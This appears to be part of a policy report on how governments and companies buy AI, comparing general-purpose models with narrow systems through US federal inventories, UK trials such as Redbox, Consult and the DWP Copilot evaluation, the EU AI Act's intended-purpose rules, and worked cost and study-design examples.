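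The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't file inventories, and other agencies leave out national security systems. The record therefore omits both GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, and Maven, its much more specialised target-finding system. Including the missing systems could shift the balance toward either general or narrow AI.

Retired systems also soon disappear from the inventories. OMB requires agencies to list a retired use in only one further inventory, which has no field for what replaced it. Public entries have no permanent ID number, so Das and colleagues had to match names and descriptions to follow systems from year to year. They linked 1,332 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had deployed 584 of these by 2024, and a year later they had retired 80 of them, or 14%. If general models were displacing narrow systems, narrow systems should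 be overrepresented among the 80, but the team didn't break down retirements by type of AI.

### Narrow systems that agencies kept

NASA reported 18 AI uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025, an increase that accounts for more than a quarter of the growth in the federal inventory. Its entries made science the largest category in government. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA's use of AI had not changed much, but that the agency had begun listing research projects it previously left out. Scientists who train models on telescope data also probably never considered buying a chatbot instead, so the increase is a better reason to distrust the totals than to think agencies have turned toward narrow systems.

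Stronger evidence comes from narrow tools that agencies still use in work with serious consequences. According to GAO's 2026 audit, airport checkpoints use face-matching software and VA uses seizure-detection software. Das and colleagues found others in the 2025 inventory. The Social Security Administration uses a model to pick out disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly, and the Justice Department uses PATTERN to score prisoners' risk of reoffending. These agencies had access to cheap general models by late 2025, but there is no sign that those models replaced the narrow tools.

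However, a chatbot was never a realistic option for some of these jobs, such as monitoring VA patients for seizures. Purchasing incentives can change a decision only when both kinds of system could plausibly do the work, which is more common with documents than with brain recordings.

The inventory can't show whether general models make more mistakes than narrow systems would have made, because even complete entries wouldn't include error rates. The 445 high-impact uses would be the best place to look for unsafe choices, but Brookings found that more than 85% of those deployed lacked some of the required information about managing risks. VA reported 215 of the 445, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice assistant for its call centres, according to GovExec. VA has since filled in many of its missing answers.

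### From narrow to general, or from built to bought?

An agency can move from a narrow system to a general one, and it can move from building its own AI to buying a commercial product. People easily confuse these two changes because ChatGPT is both general and commercial. Each kind of system can come from either source:

| | Built in-house or to order | Bought as a commercial product |
|---|---|---|
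| **Narrow** | SoKat, VA's suicide-risk tool | VA's seizure-detection software |
| **General** | NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot | ChatGPT Enterprise |

Castellacci found that, among systems whose source was recorded, agencies had built 52% of their predictive models in-house but only 15% of their computer vision systems. Both kinds of system are mostly narrow, so an agency that buys more commercial AI isn't necessarily buying more general AI.

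The inventories allow a rough comparison of sources between 2024 and 2025. Das and colleagues give each source's share of all the entries for which agencies had to answer the question. Agencies left the answer blank in about a fifth of those entries in 2024 and under 3% in 2025, so the last two columns show the shares recalculated among entries with an answer.

| Who developed it | 2024 | 2025 | 2024, answers only | 2025, answers only |
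|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | 31.8% | 34.1% | 40% | 35% |
| Contractor or vendor | 35.3% | 37.3% | 45% | 38% |
| Both | 11.7% | 26.1% | 15% | 27% |

Among entries with an answer, the shares for agency staff alone and for outside companies alone both fell, while the share for joint work nearly doubled. OMB reworded the options between the two years, which may explain some of the change. The figures don't show civilian agencies abandoning their own development for commercial products. A contractor's system isn't necessarily a commercial product, since a contractor may build a system for one agency, as happened with SoKat.

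Brookings found that outside companies had a part in 72% of fully deployed AI uses, whereas projects not yet deployed were split roughly evenly between in-house work and contracting. Agencies may be getting better at building AI, in which case more in-house systems will soon reach deployment. Or they may be able to build prototypes but need a vendor to turn them into dependable services. If so, an office with a promising narrow prototype could end up buying a general product because it can't finish its own.

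### Three systems from start to end

VA retired SoKat in January 2023, after deciding that it added too little to existing tools to justify its cost. GAO doesn't name those tools, but they are very unlikely to have been general chatbots, since ChatGPT was then about two months old. OneGov started more than two years later.

Purchasing incentives toward general models therefore don't explain SoKat's end. A custom tool for one job is expensive, and cost did matter, but VA weighed it against what the tool added, as an agency should for a chatbot. Without knowing SoKat's price or accuracy, it is hard to judge whether VA decided correctly.

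FEMA's narrow model for assessing damage had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, but the agency chose to keep the vendor for another 12 months. In February 2026, officials told GAO that FEMA had retired the system.

FEMA also reportedly retired its generative hazard-planning tool. An agency moving from narrow systems to general models would have had more reason to keep that tool. GAO gives no reason for either retirement and names no replacement for the damage model. The damage model's errors may have contributed to its retirement, as may a wider change at FEMA that affected both tools. There is no evidence that a general model took over the damage model's work or that a purchasing rule led to its retirement.

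Of the 13 acquisitions in GAO's audit, agencies had retired one of the four generative systems and two of the nine others. The rates are almost the same, though the sample is far too small to rule out a real difference.

The Air Force developed NIPRGPT, a chatbot like ChatGPT, for staff across the Defense Department. The Wright Brothers Institute helped through a partnership intermediary agreement, which falls outside the usual purchasing rules. GAO doesn't name a successor, but the obvious candidate is GenAI.mil, which gives department staff the same kind of service using commercial models. NIPRGPT was probably one of the "homebrew" chat tools that staff used before GenAI.mil.

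NIPRGPT was already a general chatbot, so a move to GenAI.mil would be a change from in-house to commercial AI and would not be evidence about narrow systems. The Defense Department's July 2025 agreements with four leading AI companies may well have encouraged the move, but staff might also have preferred the commercial models because they were better.

### What would establish cause

The growth of general models could reflect purchasing incentives, better technology or both. To separate the two causes, a researcher could compare similar purchases before and after a change in price or rules, with buyers the change didn't affect as a control group.

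Suppose a new rule makes general models easier to buy for some agencies but not for others. Among purchases for sorting documents, the general share rises from 30% to 55% at the affected agencies and from 28% to 45% at the rest. The estimated effect of the rule is:

(55 − 30) − (45 − 28) = 8 percentage points

The other 17 points of the rise would probably have happened anyway, for instance because the models improved. This reasoning, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same pace without the rule.

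An effect of that size would be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need about 1,100 purchases in each group both before and after the change, or roughly 4,400 purchases for similar tasks. That is more than all the entries in the 2025 inventory. An effect of 20 points would take only about 700 purchases, so the researcher could detect a strong push toward general models in federal records much sooner than a mild one.

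The start of the $1 deals is a poor test of whether price drives agencies' choices, because nearly every civilian agency got the offers at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The end of the deals is more promising because the dates differ. ChatGPT's introductory price expired on September 30, 2026, while Gemini's runs until the end of February 2027. If agencies that relied on ChatGPT began buying more narrow systems in those five months than agencies that relied on Gemini, price would be a likely cause. However, many ChatGPT users would probably switch to Gemini instead.

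GSA's clause on language models offers another test because, since October 2026, it has added duties to models bought through GSA's contracts but not to those bought elsewhere. A researcher could look for a move toward narrow systems among GSA orders alone. Buyers who dislike the clause might order the same chatbot through another contract, so the study would have to track buyers across both routes.

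Records of individual decisions could also help, such as a purchase file showing that officials priced a narrow system and rejected it because approval would take too long. The closest example so far is FEMA's account of its hazard-planning tool, in which officials used an existing contract because of a deadline. But they didn't explain why they wanted a general model.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of matched purchases. GAO and Brookings describe how agencies acquire and use AI, Castellacci classifies the uses, and Das and colleagues track how agencies' answers change. None of them tests whether a price or a rule changed what an agency bought.

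The inventories make such a test unnecessarily hard. In 2024, agencies had to report contract numbers, which researchers can use to find prices, but they did not have to report the type of AI. In 2025, they had to report the type of AI and the vendor's name, but not the contract number. The uses that Das and colleagues linked could supply both the contract number and the type of AI for some systems, but those systems were all in the 2024 inventory, before the $1 deals began.

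OMB could fix much of this by keeping the question about type, bringing back contract numbers, and asking whether a system runs on a general-purpose model and what it replaced. A researcher could then find two offices that bought software for the same job, one before a price change and one after, and compare what they chose and how much they paid.

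## Other governments and company buyers

US federal rules and the AI market often push agencies in the same direction, so it's hard to separate their effects using American evidence alone. Buyers outside those rules offer a rough comparison. Britain has neither OneGov nor FedRAMP's priority queue, and public procurement law doesn't apply to private companies. If these buyers are also moving toward general models, US federal rules are probably not the main cause of the shift.

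### Redbox and the software Britain already had

The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the British government, built a general-purpose chatbot called Redbox for civil servants. Staff could chat with it about their own documents or anything else, and choose which leading language model answered, according to *Redbox*, an official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. At its peak, 5,330 officials used it for work such as summarising long documents and drafting briefing notes.

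In October 2025 the UK government announced that it would stop developing Redbox. Microsoft Copilot and similar tools now worked inside software that officials already had, and often came "as part of existing software deals", according to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The team retired Redbox's code in December.

A general assistant bought from a vendor had therefore replaced one built in-house. The US Air Force did much the same with its own chatbot, NIPRGPT. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* links the closure to GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon unveiled on December 9, 2025. Two governments with different purchasing rules gave up similar tools within months of each other, which suggests that commercial assistants had become good enough and easy enough to get.

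Britain's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) instead made its copy of Redbox more specialised. It renamed the tool DBT Assist and replaced the blank chat window with a menu of tools for specific tasks. In *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) describe one that checks the quality of papers for ministers and another that pulls company information from internal databases. They argue that the most valuable government AI applications "aren't the most general ones". They were writing about their own department's product and gave no error rates, but DBT had already tried Copilot and still thought the specialised tools were worth building.

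In May 2026 the science department disclosed that it had closed three more specialised pilots along with Redbox. Parlex searched parliamentary debates, Caddy helped advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and Medguard supported pharmacists. The minister, Ian Murray, wrote that several of the closed pilots "are now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms", according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

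That sentence is better evidence of general products displacing specialised ones than anything in the US federal inventories. "Several" presumably means at least one pilot besides Redbox. But Murray didn't name the platforms, and he also wanted to free engineers for other work. At least one of the closed tools, Parlex, wasn't strictly narrow, because it ran on OpenAI's GPT, according to a freedom of information response in News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, an archived news article. If Copilot replaced Parlex, officials moved from a confined deployment of a general model to an open-ended one. The report of Murray's letter mentions no test of whether the new platforms answer questions about Parliament as well as Parlex did.

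### The specialised tools that survived

The department kept Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes, and Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital records. Consult also runs on an OpenAI model, so it is a confined deployment. The government has tested it fairly thoroughly.

In a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. Experts needed another 22 hours to check the results. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one.

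The F1 score is fairer. It accounts for both missed themes and wrongly added ones, and a perfect score is 1. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. *Insights*, the incubator's collection of evaluations, describes reviewers as changing or keeping Consult's suggestions. People who start from a suggestion may be more inclined to accept it, so the scores could still be somewhat inflated.

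Extract did less well on its own. The incubator analysed over 400 planning records and found that the tool often produced a good draft but needed a person to correct it. Even with those corrections, the team estimated that Extract could cut the time councils spend on these records by about half. By June 2026, every local planning authority in England could use it.

Britain also tested a public chatbot with a limited scope before releasing it widely. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat 26,000 questions about government services, and the team measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). A similar trial could have helped New York catch MyCity's wrong advice about workers' tips.

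Experts can mark the outputs of both Consult and Extract, which makes their budgets easier to defend. Copilot has no single output to mark, so officials have mostly evaluated it by asking its users.

### A Copilot trial with a comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits system, tried the paid version of Microsoft 365 Copilot from October 2024 to March 2025. It gave licences to 3,549 office staff, none of them in jobcentres. DWP (2026) published the results in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*.

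The department surveyed every licence holder and received 1,716 replies, a response rate of 48%. It also invited 9,300 staff without licences, chosen to match the first group's grades and business areas, and 27% of them replied. Analysts compared the two groups' answers, using regression to adjust for differences such as job role and enthusiasm for AI. They estimated that Copilot saved its users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users saved the most time on searching for information and writing emails.

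The comparison group makes this a better study than most, but DWP acknowledges three serious weaknesses. Staff volunteered or were nominated by colleagues for licences, so users may have been unusually keen. Nobody measured how long the tasks took before the trial. The times in minutes were people's own estimates, and someone who enjoys a tool and wants to keep it might easily overestimate its speed.

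DBT's smaller trial suggests that this matters. DBT assigned about 30% of its 1,000 licences at random. Participants recorded their tasks in a week-long diary, which only 32% returned. The analysts counted time as lost if someone discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. They found that Copilot saved a little time on most tasks and added time to a few, such as scheduling. DBT's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no evidence that the savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement.

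Neither trial compared Copilot with a narrow system, and neither would have detected misfiled letters like those at the benefits office. DWP asked about quality, and 73% of users thought their work had improved, but clerks who don't know they have misfiled a letter can't report it in a survey.

DWP also gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, a month after the trial ended and nine months before it published the evaluation. The evaluation didn't cover the free version, which lacked access to the department's data.

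Gareth Davies, who heads Britain's National Audit Office, asked in 2026 who was making sure that "all these Copilot licences" delivered the expected gains, according to Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* (2026). His office then published its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies. Government Transformation's *NAO publishes good practice guidance for public sector AI adoption* reports that the guide cautions them against assuming that time saved by individuals becomes a gain for the whole organisation.

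Davies didn't assume specialised tools were safer. He praised software that redacts sensitive details from police recordings and could save over 11,000 days a month if every force used it. But he also recalled an early attempt by the tax authority to find child benefit fraud by matching data, which wrongly caught many innocent people.

### How Britain buys

British purchasing rules, like American ones, push departments toward suppliers that are already approved. A department can order from a framework, a list of approved suppliers with agreed terms, in 2 to 12 weeks, while a full competition takes at least 24. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on these frameworks, but departments can get their models through approved cloud companies.

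Specialised vendors can use the fast route too. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the government's dynamic purchasing system for AI has 598 suppliers, 85% of them small or medium-sized. These roughly 500 smaller firms far outnumber the companies OneGov has signed, but a place on the list doesn't guarantee sales.

Britain also has a procedure that could help a buyer choose between a general model and a narrow system. Shortlisted suppliers build working prototypes in two to six weeks, and the buyer picks a winner after seeing them run. The whole process takes six to 10 weeks. A British benefits office could give the same letters to a general vendor and a narrow one and count the mistakes. But suppliers pay for their own prototypes, which is harder for a small company that has to train a model from scratch than for one that only has to write instructions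 for GPT.

UK public bodies have signed more than 280 AI deals without competition since Labour took office in July 2024, worth over £500 million in total, according to *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) by the campaign group Good Law Project. The group took its figures from a procurement data company. The totals don't separate general models from narrow systems, and a department can award a contract directly to either kind of vendor. But when only one supplier makes an offer, the buyer doesn't have to consider whether another kind of system would do the job better.

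Departments have also had to make these choices without a common strategy. In January 2025 the National Audit Office's *Public services can benefit from government improving how it works* called for one covering technology suppliers "who are bigger than government themselves". The science department planned to publish a strategy in March 2026 on when to build technology and when to buy it, but paused it to focus on renegotiating large contracts. It disclosed the pause in the same letter as the closed pilots, so the government had decided to drop Parlex before publishing its advice on such decisions.

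A newer programme gives British companies some help competing with the largest vendors. On December 2, 2026, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the programme's first two winners. Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026) reports that Arondite gets £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the systems around them, and Doubleword gets £2 million to host open-weight models for government. Both contracts should reduce dependence on any one vendor. Like USAi, though, Doubleword's service mainly makes it easier to swap one general model for another.

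### The European Union's question about purpose

The EU's AI Act pushes more clearly toward systems with a defined job. Its heaviest duties depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act lists deciding who is eligible for public benefits as a high-risk purpose.

Suppose a benefits office in Lyon buys a classifier that a company sells for assessing claims. The company is the provider, so it has to manage the system's risks, document how it works, design it for human oversight and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The office must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and assess its effects on people's fundamental rights.

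If the office buys a general chatbot sold as a writing aid and starts using it to decide claims, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then takes on a provider's duties as well as its own, and would have to document a model that it didn't train and can't inspect. The chatbot's vendor would normally have to help, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

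A letter sorter faces much lighter rules because the Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and its preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a tool that ranked claimants by how likely they were to be lying would still be high-risk.

As written, these rules favour narrow systems and confined deployments over open-ended assistants for serious decisions. A vendor could sell a confined general model for assessing claims and accept the provider's duties, which would leave the office in the same position as if it had bought the classifier. But those duties could discourage small companies from selling claims classifiers at all. An office might then buy the writing aid, and its examiners might quietly use it on claims. The Act would forbid this, but the use might go undetected, much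 as US agencies can miss undeclared high-impact uses.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for purposes such as benefits decisions. On either timetable, the duties would apply during at least part of a three-year contract signed at the end of 2026.

The EU also has voluntary model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The buyer describes the system and its intended purpose in an annex, and many of the supplier's duties refer to that description. A paragraph is enough to describe a letter sorter, but the buyer of a general assistant has to write either a long list of uses or something like "office tasks", which commits the supplier to very little.

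Buyers may need similar clauses for how staff work with a system. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that tenders rarely specify this and so leave it to vendors. In their example, a case-handling system must let staff override every recommendation, and must log both the recommendation and the final decision. A classifier that makes one recommendation per claim could easily meet this requirement, but a chatbot might include a recommendation halfway through a summary, and the log wouldn't show which sentence had influenced the examiner. Abbasi and colleagues have not yet tested their proposals in a real purchase.

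### American cities and states

Cities have fewer specialists than national governments and depend even more on what companies sell. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 19 employees in seven cities. All seven used AI they had bought, for purposes ranging from talking with residents to helping the police, and five couldn't build their own.

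Employees repeatedly said that AI had to go through the city's existing purchasing process, with its laws, guidelines and habits. A city can't use that process to examine a product it doesn't buy separately. For example, San Francisco got Copilot Chat with its existing Microsoft licence at no extra cost. A city that wanted a narrow tool for sorting residents' complaints would have to start a purchase, but it could receive a general assistant as part of software it had bought years earlier. Seven cities are too few to show how common this is.

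Measured results from cities and states are scarce and vary a lot. Long Beach, California, tested and then paused a chatbot called Elby that answered residents' questions. An official said Elby "really didn't noticeably improve the user experience" compared with ordinary search bars, Government Technology reported. This is a rare comparison of a chatbot with a simpler tool for the same job, but it relied on a satisfaction survey rather than counts of right and wrong answers.

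Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to 175 employees in a pilot that began in 2024, and they reported saving an average of 95 minutes on days when they used it, five times DWP's estimate for Copilot. The state had no comparison group, and people tend to use an assistant on days when they have work it can help with, so the difference may not mean that ChatGPT suited Pennsylvania's staff better.

A more restricted chatbot seems to have helped caseworkers answer questions about benefits. Nava, the company that developed it, estimates that it raised the accuracy of their responses by 42% in relative terms. That could mean a rise from 50% to 71%, for example, which would be a large improvement. Although the estimate comes from the vendor, it measures accuracy, unlike Pennsylvania's figures for minutes saved or Long Beach's satisfaction scores.

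### Companies without procurement law

AI use is growing quickly in private companies too. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The most common use was analysing written text, which both chatbots and narrow classifiers can do, so the survey doesn't show which kind of system the companies chose.

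A private insurer faces several of the same pressures as the benefits office, even though no law prescribes how it buys. Before it shares customers' data with a new vendor, its security team will usually send a questionnaire asking, for example, where the vendor stores data and who can read it. If each review takes 40 hours, five narrow tools from five vendors would require 200 hours of review. An assistant from the company that already hosts the insurer's email might need only a short update to an existing review, which is the same advantage FedRAMP gives general products.

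Seat licences and bundled office software work much the same way in companies as in government. Managers can try a general AI assistant on a new task without asking for more money, but they have to make a budget request for a narrow tool.

Companies still have good reasons to use narrow models, especially for tasks they repeat millions of times. The cost of building a narrow system is mostly fixed, so high volume spreads it over more uses. A bank that checks card payments for fraud also needs an answer in a fraction of a second and has years of labelled examples to train on.

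Suppose a narrow letter sorter costs $150,000 to build and test, and then a tenth of a cent per letter to run. A general model costs one cent per letter and nothing to build. If they are equally accurate, the narrow sorter saves 0.9 cents per letter and pays for itself after:

$150,000 ÷ $0.009 ≈ 16.7 million letters

Now suppose the narrow sorter also misfiles one letter fewer in every hundred, and each mistake costs $30 of staff time to put right. That saves another 30 cents per letter on average:

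$150,000 ÷ ($0.009 + $0.30) ≈ 485,000 letters

An insurer that receives five million letters a year would recover the cost in about five weeks, while the benefits office, with 100,000 letters a year, would need almost five years. In this example the savings come almost entirely from accuracy, so a buyer that never counts errors would conclude that it needs nearly 17 million letters to justify a narrow system.

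A small office, public or private, may therefore be right to choose the general model. Several benefits offices that handle similar letters could share the cost of a narrow sorter, as English planning authorities share Extract. Companies in the same industry will often be less willing to share one, because they compete with one another.

### Pressures that would survive a change in the rules

Some of the pressure toward general models comes from the way companies build and sell them, and it affects British departments and private insurers as well as US agencies. If Congress abolished FedRAMP's priority queue, OneGov's sales thresholds and the commercial preference, US agencies would still get assistants inside their office software, each new vendor would still need a security review, and narrow systems would still be expensive for small offices.

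Public rules can strengthen these pressures or work against them. The FedRAMP queue gives conversational assistants an advantage that the market didn't give them, while the EU's AI Act gives public bodies a legal reason to prefer products sold for one declared purpose. Britain's prototype competitions favour neither general nor narrow systems but make them easier to compare. The effect of any of these rules on what agencies buy is hard to determine, because countries also differ in their budgets, their engineers and their existing contracts with Microsoft.

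Academic research can't yet fill the gap. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed influential papers on AI in public administration and found that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support. Readers may therefore take a finding about a benefits formula in one country as a finding about "AI in government", though it is a poor guide to chatbots in another country.

Companies and public agencies also differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. An insurer that keeps misplacing claims will lose some customers, so even a manager who never measured the error rate may eventually notice the lost revenue. If a public agency misfiles someone's disability claim, that person can't take it to a competing benefits office. Companies can also ignore harm to people who aren't their customers, but a public agency gets less warning from the people it serves, so it has a greater need to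 test a system before relying on it.
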